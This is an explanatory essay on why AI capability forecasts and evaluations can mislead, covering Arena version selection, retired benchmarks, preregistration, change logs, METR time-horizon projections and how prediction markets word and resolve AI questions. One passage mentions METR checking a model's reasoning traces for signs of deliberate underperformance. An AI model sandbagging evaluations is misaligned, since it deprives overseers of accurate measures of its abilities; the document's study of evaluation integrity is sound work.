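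Both sides' figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of luck alone. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way. If those are 95 percent intervals, the standard error was about ten points, and picking the best of 27 equally good versions would add about 20 points to the score. LMArena's estimate implies a standard error of about five points, which would add about ten. Both gains are well below 50 points, but either could still move a model up several places, since four models scored between the identical copies, which were 17 points apart.

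LMArena said that if more than ten models had gone through private testing in parallel, it would label a score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. The new votes remove the luck involved in choosing a version because they play no part in that choice. However, they arrive after most of the launch coverage has appeared, and they don't show how the other 26 versions performed.

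### Good reasons to change a test

Developers need to change the tests they report because old ones soon stop being useful. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, which it had published in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have come across its tasks or solutions in training. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI audited the 27.6 percent of tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent of these, or about 16 percent of the whole benchmark, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The research group Epoch AI also marks the benchmark as flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI therefore had good reason to drop the benchmark, but anyone who had forecast OpenAI's next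 score on it lost the obvious source for the result.

A replacement test can unintentionally favor new models. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 system card that its standard test for disallowed content had become too easy to show small changes. Later cards, including the one for GPT-5.6, use a harder set built around conversations in which OpenAI's existing models had not responded ideally. Suppose an old model and a new model each fail in 10 percent of conversations, independently of each other. On a test made up only of the old model's failures, the old model would score zero and the new one 90 percent, although they are equally safe. The real effect will be smaller because models from the same company probably share many failures. OpenAI could measure the effect by also testing both models on a fresh random sample of conversations.

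Anthropic made several reasonable changes to its autonomy tests that together replaced most of the original plan. Its first safety policy, from 2023, named placeholder tasks for checking whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. In 2024 Anthropic used different tasks. That October it disclosed the change in a list of cases where it had not met the full letter of the policy, and explained that an ambiguity in the old text could have required it to update the policy as well. Anthropic judged the new tasks more accurate, which is plausible because placeholders are meant to be temporary, but a company can support such a claim by running the old tasks one last time and publishing both sets of results.

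By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, so the tests could no longer rule out that it could do an entry-level researcher's job. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five people initially gave an answer other than "unlikely", the lowest option. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

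People can misread a survey question in either direction, but Anthropic rechecked only the answers that pointed to danger, so it could correct only the errors that made the model look too capable. METR called this a minor issue and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. It was more concerned that the lowest answer option covered every probability from 0 to 50 percent. Staff estimates of how much the model raised their own productivity also varied widely, from 30 to 700 percent, according to the system card as quoted in *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026).

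METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, mainly because of METR's own tests and months of public use without credible reports of such automation. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. The switch from tests to a survey was understandable, but Anthropic could have planned for it. Before training Opus 4.6, Anthropic could have registered that if its tests became saturated, it would survey at least 50 staff, let them give any percentage, and recheck a random sample of all the answers.

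### Fixing the list and publishing all of it

The most direct remedy is for a developer to publish its list of tests before it knows the results. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gives a thorough example of such a list. Before collecting data, the researchers put their predictions, pass criteria, exact prompts and scoring programs into one file. They recorded its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. Any change required a new version with its own hash and a note in the published results. Their software also stopped if a developer's service returned a different model version from the one they had specified.

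The physics researchers could name exact versions because the models were already out. For an unreleased model, a developer has to set a rule for identifying the version instead, such as "the version that paying customers receive on the first day". The developer also has to list its evaluations early, ideally before post-training begins, because developers see results throughout that stage. Outside researchers can get a similar safeguard by registering their analysis before the next model comes out, as Thomas and colleagues did.

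A developer that lists its tests early has less freedom to replace those that go out of date. For example, a list written in mid-2025 would probably have included SWE-bench Verified. A developer can also defeat the purpose of a list by including only tests it expects the model to pass, or so many tests that it can advertise whichever ones go well. Naming ten headline tests in advance, including some that competitors already use, would make both tactics harder.

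An advance list of tests achieves little unless the developer publishes a result for each one or explains why there is none. Singh and colleagues similarly recommended that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each developer to testing perhaps three versions at a time. If all 27 of Meta's scores were public, readers could judge how much of the best one was due to luck.

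Publishing weak results helps competitors, and publishing the details of a biological weapons test could help an attacker. For dangerous subjects, a developer could publish only that it ran the test and whether the model crossed the threshold. Requiring developers to publish every result also gives them a reason to run fewer tests, since they may have to explain each result.

A developer can most easily get around the rule by trying the tests privately and starting the official run only when the result looks good. It can also declare a bad run a technical failure, or publish late. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that 13 percent of developers' own evaluations in its data appeared after the model's release. Fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half later. A deadline would address late publication, but only someone with access to the developer's computing records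 could detect private trial runs.

Published reports alone don't show which results are missing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents a system that gathers public test results and rates how completely developers report them, but acknowledges that the system covers only the results it can collect. The paper expresses the hope of linking these results to preregistration records once a system for preregistration exists. Readers could then compare the tests a developer planned with the ones it reported.

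### Letting outsiders choose

A developer can't pick favourable tests if someone else chooses them. Suppose an evaluator has a bank of 20 tests, and Northfield's model does badly on four of them. If the evaluator draws five at random after Northfield has handed over the model, the draw has a 72 percent chance of including at least one of those four. Drawing ten tests raises the chance to 96 percent. A random draw also guards against an evaluator who wants the model to fail. Both sides can check the draw if they agree beforehand to base it on the result of a future public lottery.

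The evaluator has to build many more tests than it uses and replace any that leak. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) lists rotated holdouts, which are hidden tasks that testers regularly replace, as one way to keep repeated testing affordable. Outsiders also need enough time with the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get little time and limited access and information. It proposes three standard levels of access, from sending prompts with minimal background information to examining the model's internals with comprehensive documentation.

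A developer can also evade this remedy by restricting evaluators' access. Evaluators with two days and no special tools may record a low score for a dangerous model, and the developer wants a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities. The report therefore needs to describe the evaluators' access as well as the score.

A developer can also gain influence over the test or the evaluator. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to it, but according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's result. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of its risk report, but it didn't, and it removed no text. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove only sensitive information. If a developer uses a veto like Anthropic's, the public may never learn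 that a critical review exists.

### Logging every change

Any plan made months in advance will need changes, so the record has to show what changed and how much it mattered. *IatroBench* (2026), a medical test of language models, includes a table that sets each registered analysis beside the one the researchers actually ran. For one hypothesis, they had registered a plan to exclude empty answers, but they later scored GPT-5.2's empty answers as 4. They disclose that under the registered method, five of the six models met the criterion and GPT-5.2 did not. The record should also state whether anyone had seen the results when they decided on each change, because nobody can tailor a change to results they haven't seen.

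Researchers have a reason to leave deviations out of a log if every entry carries a penalty. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), the researchers had committed to calling all their claims "descriptive only" if they recorded any deviation. They recorded one in their fourth study and followed the rule. A company with a product to sell might have decided the deviation was too small to record. *Safety Under Scaffolding* takes a milder approach. It numbers each deviation, including a change of its main statistical method, and tests whether the conclusions hold under different choices.

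Logs can also be too vague to be useful. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will test for dangerous capabilities and respond to the results. Where developers had published an account of the revision, they did not specifically identify 64 percent of the material changes, including 30 percent that they did not mention even in general terms. They did not specifically identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one. For instance, Google DeepMind removed the example "2x" from a threshold for accelerating AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

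Zhu was the only human who coded the changes, and the language models that checked the coding often disagreed about which announcements were clear and which were vague. The range from 30 to 64 percent is therefore more trustworthy than either figure alone.

Zhu wants developers to list every material change and whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, is an alternative that takes little effort. In the one redlined revision Zhu traced, the redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries omitted two. A developer can still hide an important change among hundreds of edits to style, or publish redlines only when convenient. Anthropic published them for five of seven revisions, but not for the largest one.

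System cards need the same treatment, because developers edit them after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a dated changelog that includes a correction as small as 70.7 to 70.6 percent. ConductAtlas (2026), an outside service, stores hashes of successive versions of companies' documents. In July it recorded a change to OpenAI's page for the GPT-5.5 system card that affected only links to other articles. Such a service can show that a developer deleted a published result, but it can't detect results the developer never published.

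## Predictions by outside researchers and evaluators

Outsiders have to forecast from what developers publish. They know the release dates and test scores of past models, and they can estimate the computing power used to train them. These figures are enough for useful forecasts of a new model's test scores, though the errors have often been several percentage points or more. Some evaluators also get to test a model before its release, which gives them better information but makes them depend on the developer.

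### One person's forecasts of GPT-4

In February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4, Stephen McAleese published forecasts for it using only public information. He estimated the computing power used to train the model, used published scaling laws to predict its loss from that, and converted the loss into a predicted score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. His forecast was 79.4 percent. The record at the time was 75.2 percent, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent.

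McAleese later reviewed his forecasts and called this one fairly accurate, because his prediction of 79.4 percent was only 8.1 percent below GPT-4's actual score of 86.4 percent. A reader objected that it makes more sense to compare error rates when scores are near the top of a scale. McAleese had predicted an error rate of 20.6 percent, about one and a half times the actual 13.6 percent. Both calculations are correct, but nobody had chosen between them beforehand. On either measure, his forecast was closer to GPT-4's score than the previous record was.

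His other forecasts had mixed results. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4 used about four times as much computing power as he had predicted, which helps explain why the score he predicted was too low. He expected a text-only model, but GPT-4 also accepts images. He also expected it to accept about 8,000 tokens at a time, which was true of one version but not another. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so its staff could already have checked most of these forecasts on the day he published them.

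### Predicting one test from others

McAleese's method requires estimating computing power, which most frontier developers no longer disclose. It also treats a given amount of computing power as equally useful to every developer. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) avoided both problems by estimating a model's capability from its scores on ordinary benchmarks.

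"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" analyzed the results of 77 openly available models on eight benchmarks to find a few underlying dimensions that accounted for the differences. One dimension, roughly general capability, explained nearly 80 percent of the variation. Adding two more, which reflected reasoning and programming, raised the total to about 97 percent. Within a family of similar models, general capability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

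To predict a model's score on some other test, the researchers used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

score = *h* / (1 + e^−(*β*·*S* + *α*))

Here *S* is the model's position on the three dimensions, *β* and *α* are numbers fitted to existing models, and *h* is the highest possible score, which was usually 1. When *h* is 1 and *β*·*S* + *α* rises from −3 to −1, 1 and 3, the score rises from 5 percent to 27, 73 and 95 percent, so it changes fastest in the middle.

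The researchers fitted their curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. This was a backtest, meaning that the stronger models' results were already known but were not used to fit the curves. The curves predicted those results well, even on tasks where the weaker models had performed badly. But anyone running a backtest can keep adjusting the method until it works. So in May 2024 the researchers also registered their fitted curves in the first version of the paper and promised to report after four months how well the curves had predicted the results of new models.

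By 1 September 2024 they had 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, one of the most capable open models at the time. The registered curves accurately predicted scores on subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The curves were also reasonably good at predicting scores on school mathematics problems when models reasoned step by step. When models answered these problems directly, the forecasts were "a bit off" but still better than those based on computing power.

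This is stronger evidence than the backtest because the researchers fixed the curves before these models came out. But the curves give a single predicted score with no range, so the researchers had to judge what counted as reasonable. They also reported good results on three harder benchmarks, but they had fitted new curves for those, so the results don't test the registered curves.

The method also can't forecast results for a model that nobody has tested, because it needs the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks. It would suit an evaluator with a few days of early access, who could run those benchmarks and register forecasts for more resource-intensive tests.

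### Forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six methods of forecasting the best benchmark score that any model would reach by a given date, using 38 models and six benchmarks. Each method started from an input that is available in advance, either the release date or computing power. From that input, they predicted the benchmark score directly, or first predicted general capability or a Chatbot Arena rating and converted that into a score. They fitted each method to the oldest models, predicted the scores of the next group, added that group to the data and repeated.

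| Method | Typical error starting from computing power | Typical error starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through the Arena rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through general capability | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

The release date probably works well because it reflects both growing computing power and better training methods. The researchers used the Arena rating for their real forecasts because almost every frontier model has one, although general capability had done slightly better. However, private testing of many versions can inflate these ratings. Some backtests covered only two months, so they show little about how the method performs over a year.

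In February 2025 the researchers published two sets of forecasts for January 2026. One assumed their own simple test setup, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task, and the other assumed the best setups on public leaderboards.

| Test | Simple setup | Best public setup |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.73 | no forecast |

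The forecast of 87 percent was at least six points too high. The best score was 80.9 percent when OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so the best score in January can't have been higher. Another passage in the same paper gives 85 percent for early 2026, which would reduce the error to four points. Both figures were closer than a forecast of no change, which would have been almost 19 points too low, since the best public setup using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 62.2 percent when the researchers wrote the paper.

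Some of the researchers had worried about the opposite error, that the forecasts were too conservative, because the method ignored models that spend more computing power on reasoning, according to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a summary by Apollo Research, where some of the team worked. Scores did rise quickly at first. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum comment from August 2025, puts the best score at 75 percent, up from about 64 percent in the spring. Progress then slowed to about six points in six months.

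Flaws in the test may be part of the explanation. The forecasting formula used a ceiling of 100 percent, but OpenAI later audited the test and found faulty checks in about 16 percent of the tasks. A model that hadn't seen the expected answers in training would struggle to score much above 84 percent. A forecaster who had known this in February 2025 could have set a lower ceiling.

The 54 percent forecast is harder to score because scoring it requires running the researchers' simple setup on the best models of January 2026, and nobody seems to have published such a result. The paper also includes no arrangement for anyone to rerun Cybench or RE-Bench on that date. For RE-Bench, the researchers relied on scores that METR shared with them, and METR now reports those tasks mainly as part of a combined measure.

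The researchers attached no probabilities to their forecasts for January, but they gave 95 percent intervals for when models would reach certain scores. The interval for reaching 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified with the best setup ran from October 2025 to September 2027. The interval for reaching a human expert's score on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033. That second interval may accurately reflect the researchers' uncertainty, but at almost eight years it is too wide to help a company decide when to have its precautions ready.

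### Asking an AI system

An AI system can also make the forecast. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 written descriptions of tests, without the tests' names or results, and asked it to predict the scores of GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On 1,523 results from papers published in 2025, its predictions were off by an average of 14.8 points, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the average score. In a small comparison on 140 results, GPT-5 did better than seven doctoral students, who were off by 19.6 points.

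The researchers tried to keep the forecaster from seeing the answers. When they let GPT-5 search the web freely, about 70 percent of the papers containing the answers became identifiable, so they switched to a restricted search tool. They also had GPT-5 forecast 79 results from newly released papers that outside search engines hadn't indexed. Its forecasts were off by 14.1 points on average, which suggests that it wasn't simply remembering results.

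An average miss of 14.8 points is still large. If the errors follow a bell curve, an 80 percent interval has to be about 48 points wide, and Ann's interval for Northfield's model was only 18 points wide. GPT-5 was better at judging which of two versions of a test would be harder, so a forecaster could use it to pick tests on which the next model is unlikely to get a perfect score or fail completely.

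Park and colleagues studied new tests of well-known models, whereas forecasting an unreleased model usually means predicting how a new model will do on a well-known test. GPT-5's training data probably included a great deal about GPT-4, but it would have included nothing about GPT-5's own successors.

### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in the time a person needs, that a model can complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on most of the tasks, which are mainly in software. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's curve crosses 50 percent at tasks that take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes, though the model usually finishes such tasks much faster.

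METR's original study, published in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of that work, the trend implied that models would succeed half the time at month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031. METR also suggested that the doubling time might have shortened to about four months in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons*, a later commentary, notes that only six data points supported this.

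Later models can be used to score both rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. From there, doubling every seven months would give 2.7 hours a year later, and doubling every four months would give 6.7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of around 12 hours. By September 2026, the two rates would give 5.5 and 22 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra, a model from that month, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

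The seven-month trend was therefore much too slow. The four-month trend was closer, and measurement error could account for the rest of the gap. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) says that the error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that nobody could tell from intervals this wide whether Opus 4.6 was on trend or a year ahead of it.

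Individual forecasters who relied on the trend were also too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an early 2026 forecast of the longest time horizon at the end of that year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and the forecaster raised the median to 24 in case progress had sped up. If a work week is counted as 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra had passed 24 hours by the autumn.

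Whether a forecast counts as correct can also depend on the version of the measure. METR replaced some of its tasks in January 2026 and corrected a modelling mistake in March. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20 percent. A forecast of "at least 12 hours" could therefore have been correct in February and incorrect in March without any new test.

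### A six-month projection for OpenAI

METR made a more formal projection in November 2025, in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to set an upper limit on what OpenAI's models might be able to do by April 2026. METR resampled its data many times, calculated a current horizon and a growth rate from each sample, and projected each horizon forward at its growth rate. It assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use 60 days before the release, which raises the projection by about 40 percent if horizons double every four months. It used the value that only 2.5 percent of the samples exceeded as the upper limit.

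The projection gave 13 hours and 25 minutes, and METR thought that most reasonable ways of making it would give an upper limit below 20 hours. METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max itself at 2 hours and 42 minutes.

METR fixed only some of its predictions before it had inside information. The seven-month and four-month trends had been public since March, so they were genuine forecasts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They were weakly tested, because the model's result fell inside the 95 percent interval of both. The six-month projection started from METR's own measurement of the unreleased model. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject, but later received confidential information that made it more confident in the 20-hour limit.

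OpenAI's next models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, stayed well below the limit, with horizons of just under six hours. But a limit set this high should be exceeded only about once in 40 attempts, so a single success is little evidence that METR had set it correctly. The limit also applied only to OpenAI, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had almost reached it by February, two months early. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it would have had trouble showing that a model had passed 20 hours.

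METR also concluded from the projection that, if trends held, OpenAI's models would probably still fail more than half the time at tasks that take an expert over 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. Two of METR's five examples were hypothetical and the other three were at various stages of completion, so nobody could have checked the whole list in April.

The other prediction was that these models were unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, which has held up so far. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a November 2026 METR study which found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. That estimate is for a different company and a slightly different quantity, but it is far below a factor of ten.

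All these conclusions depended on the trend continuing without a break. The assumption is reasonable, but it can make a forecast almost impossible to refute, because any surprising model can count as a break. METR noticed a similar problem in its earlier report on GPT-5, which called further "incremental development" low-risk and defined "incremental" by how much capability improved. It now wants to define such forecasts by calendar time or computing power instead. It could also state in advance how large a jump would count as a break.

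EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR was uncertain what caused the acceleration. The period of faster progress began just before METR made its projection for OpenAI. A similar projection for Anthropic, based on the company's earlier progress, would probably have been too low.

Even a correct projection may not show how useful a model is. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that require judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

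Epoch AI found something similar with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number so that it can still track progress after models approach the maximum score on individual tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

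### What early access adds

Evaluators with early access can measure a model instead of guessing where it lies on a trend. They can also read its reasoning and ask the developer for information that the scores don't provide. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR examined reasoning traces for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and asked OpenAI whether it knew of any tools that would greatly improve the results. Someone with only the published scores would have to make assumptions about both.

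Outside evaluators can have little time for testing. METR got an early version of the model on 4 November and the final one on 7 November. On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results, so METR had to repeat its main tests and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. METR says on its website that a time horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

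METR also had to accept some of OpenAI's answers without verifying them, including that the model's capabilities were consistent with trends in computing power. METR assumed this was true and concluded that the model was on trend. Its own measurements supported that conclusion, but readers can't treat METR's judgment and OpenAI's as independent forecasts. An evaluator who is told that a result matches expectations may also look less hard for reasons it might be too low.

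The need for future access could affect forecasts as well. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review, and it has publicly criticised other companies' evidence, including Anthropic's staff survey. But even without explicit pressure, an evaluator knows that a developer can choose someone else next time. This is most likely to affect close calls, such as whether to describe a risk as "low" or "very low", where no outsider could show that the evaluator had been too generous.

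Evaluators could make any such effect easier to detect by registering two forecasts, one from public information before they get access and another after they talk to the developer and see the model, but before they run the main tests. Scoring both would show how much the inside information helped. If the second forecasts regularly understated what models could do, that would suggest developers' assurances were misleading the evaluator.

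Readers could also compare forecasts for developers that cooperate with forecasts for those that don't. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists eight reports made in partnership with developers between September 2024 and November 2025, and three with no company involvement. All three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download, so a difference between the groups might reflect the models rather than the developers' cooperation. With so few reports, a small bias would also take years to detect.

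## How forecasting platforms and markets write and resolve questions

Public forecasting sites collect predictions from far more people than any single evaluator does. They have to write each question so that strangers interpret it the same way. Someone also has to decide the answer, even if the developer renames the model or the test changes.

Metaculus asks its users for probabilities and scores their forecasts. Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. Manifold uses play money called mana, while Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. In 2026, users of Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket were forecasting scores on FrontierMath, a math test that Epoch AI maintains. Its hardest part, Tier 4, had 50 research-level problems until June 2026, when Epoch corrected the test while people were still forecasting the scores.

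### Writing the question

Any registered user can propose a question on Metaculus, and moderators edit the wording and choose which questions to publish. Metaculus generally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, which favours questions they can resolve by checking a public leaderboard. It would probably reject a question about the simple test setup that Pimpale and colleagues used, because nobody seems to have rerun that setup.

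The question's author also proposes a closing time, after which nobody can forecast, and a later resolution date. If the answer comes out early, staff can move the closing time back to a point when the answer was still uncertain, so that nobody earns points for predicting a published result. Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September* covered Tier 4 and three other tests and drew 143 forecasters.

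Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* is almost the same question, with a deadline four months later. Traders choose among eight score ranges. An AI system counts only if it has no unfair advantage over human mathematicians and costs no more than paying people to do the same work. If Epoch releases an updated version "with comparable difficulty", the score on that version counts. The forecaster Eli Lifland makes the final decision on how the question resolves.

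Polymarket's *Anthropic Claude score on FrontierMath Benchmark by June 30?* was narrower. It covered one developer's models on the easier Tiers 1–3, used Epoch's leaderboard, and set a deadline to the minute. Results missing from the leaderboard didn't count, but the rules also allowed "a consensus of credible reporting" as a source, so traders could still have disputed a score that appeared only in the news.

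### From many forecasts to one number

Metaculus publishes the median of its users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Suppose five people forecast 30, 40, 60, 70 and 80 percent, from oldest to newest. The plain median is 60, but if the two newest forecasts each count double, it rises to 70. Changing the 80 to 99 would make no difference, so one extreme forecaster has little influence. Metaculus hides the median when a question first opens, because the earliest forecasts could bias later ones.

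On a market, the combined forecast is a price. A Yes share on Polymarket pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Polymarket's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* at one point showed a probability of 23 percent, which corresponds to a price of about 23 cents. A trader who thinks the true chance is 40 percent expects to gain about 17 cents per share, so she buys, which pushes the price up. The price stops rising when nobody with money to spend still thinks the shares are underpriced. People who bet more therefore have more influence on the price, whereas everyone on Metaculus has one current forecast.

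When few people trade, a single bet can move the price a lot. Manifold sets prices with a formula that depends on a pool of Yes and No shares. In a simple version, the formula keeps the number of Yes shares multiplied by the number of No shares constant, and the probability of Yes is the number of No shares divided by the total number of shares. If the pool holds 100 of each, the probability is 50 percent, and a 20-mana bet on Yes raises it to 59 percent. If the pool holds 1,000 of each, the same bet raises it to only 51 percent.

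Thin markets can show probabilities that contradict each other. Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4 [metaculus]*, with only 884 mana of trading, gave a 50 percent chance that Anthropic would reach this safety level before the first half of 2028 and a 48 percent chance that it would do so before the second half. The chance can't be lower for the later deadline, but a trader would have earned very little by correcting the error. Offering many possible answers also spreads the money thinly. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* did not start with 20 ranges because they would have divided the money too much. Its top range, 30 to 100 percent, eventually had an 89 percent probability, and the site opened a second market with finer ranges.

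Long waits also distort prices. Suppose a trader is certain that an event won't happen within a year, and she could earn 5 percent by investing elsewhere. She will pay at most about 95 cents for a No share that pays $1 in a year. Yes shares can therefore stay near 5 cents even if every trader thinks the event is impossible, unless the site pays interest. This matters for rare, dangerous events, where the difference between a 0.1 percent chance and a 5 percent chance is large.

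A price also reflects traders' mistakes. On Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*, automated accounts repeatedly bet against a score above 85 percent because an Epoch analysis supposedly showed that current AI designs would plateau around 70 percent. But a trader on another market described the same analysis as an upper limit on what the models of that time could solve together with unlimited retries.

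Metaculus rewards accurate probabilities over the whole life of a question. The values in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* fit the formula 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50 percent earns 0 points, and a correct forecast of 80 percent earns 68. Giving 0.1 percent to an event that happens earns the worst possible score, −897. Someone who forecasts for only three days of a five-day question gets three-fifths of the points, so forecasters benefit from starting early and updating often.

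Prediction markets reward profit. Traders can make money by guessing how the judge will rule, or by guessing what other traders will believe next month and selling before the outcome. A purchase at 30 cents shows only that the buyer thought the shares were worth more than that, so it is hard to calculate her calibration.

| | Metaculus | Manifold | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined number | Median forecast, weighted towards recent ones | Price in play money | Price in real money |
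| Who decides the outcome | Metaculus staff | The market's creator or a named judge | Token holders, if someone disputes the proposed answer |
| Public record | Wording, dates and the history of the combined forecast | Wording, dated rule changes, trades and comments | Wording, prices and trades |
| Reward | Points, and prizes in some tournaments | Mana | Dollars |

### Deciding the answer

Metaculus makes the final decision on how each question resolves, at its sole discretion. Its staff resolve a question as "Ambiguous" if the facts remain unclear, and annul it if the facts are clear but the question didn't allow for them. Forecasters get no score in either case. If a source becomes unavailable or inadequate, staff try to find an equivalent. For especially important questions, Metaculus can name a person or group in advance to decide the answer.

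On Polymarket, a proposed outcome stands unless someone disputes it. In a dispute, holders of a digital token called UMA can vote on the outcome. Voters may also own shares in an outcome, which gives them a reason to vote for it. Kalshi decides disputes itself under its own rules.

Kalshi and Polymarket both asked who would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, but they settled their markets on the rapper Cardi B differently. *It's Not on the House*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, says she danced and mouthed lyrics but had no microphone. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi found the result ambiguous and paid out at the last price before it paused trading, 26 cents for Yes and 74 for No. Polymarket resolved its market to Yes, and traders then disputed that resolution.

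Kalshi's solution gave a 16-cent profit to someone who had bought Yes at 10 cents, although nobody had established that the event happened. Annulling the question, as Metaculus might have done, would have made the forecasts unusable as evidence but wouldn't have rewarded anyone for the confusion.

### Models that have no name yet

Market writers often have to name a model before its developer does. The rules in Orrery's copy of the Polymarket question *Will Gemini 3.2 be released on May 19?* accepted a product with exactly that name or a direct successor to Gemini 3.1. They listed versions 3.2, 3.3, 3.4 and "etc." as examples and excluded Gemini 4. A closed test didn't count as a release. Polymarket resolved the question to Yes, but the title and answer alone don't show whether Google released anything called Gemini 3.2 that day.

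Accrue's *Gemini 3.5 released by May 31?* shows a similar Polymarket rule for the next larger step. A model called Gemini 3.5 could arguably have satisfied both rules, because "etc." might cover it. The rule writers could have prevented this by listing every qualifying version number.

Another approach is to write the question without naming the model. Polymarket Explorer's *Next Google Gemini Model* shows a question about the score Google's next eligible model will get when it first appears on Chatbot Arena. The answer is No if no such model comes out by the end of 2026, or if the score remains unavailable for a week after the model appears. A No could mean a low score, a delayed release or a broken website. The price reflects all three possibilities, so it is not a forecast of the model's strength alone.

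### Scores that only the developer has measured

On 31 January 2025, Manifold resolved *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* as Yes because OpenAI had reported 32 percent for its model o3-mini. In Epoch's own test, the model scored 11 percent. In the comments on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Elliot Glazer of Epoch explained that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than ordinary users could let it.

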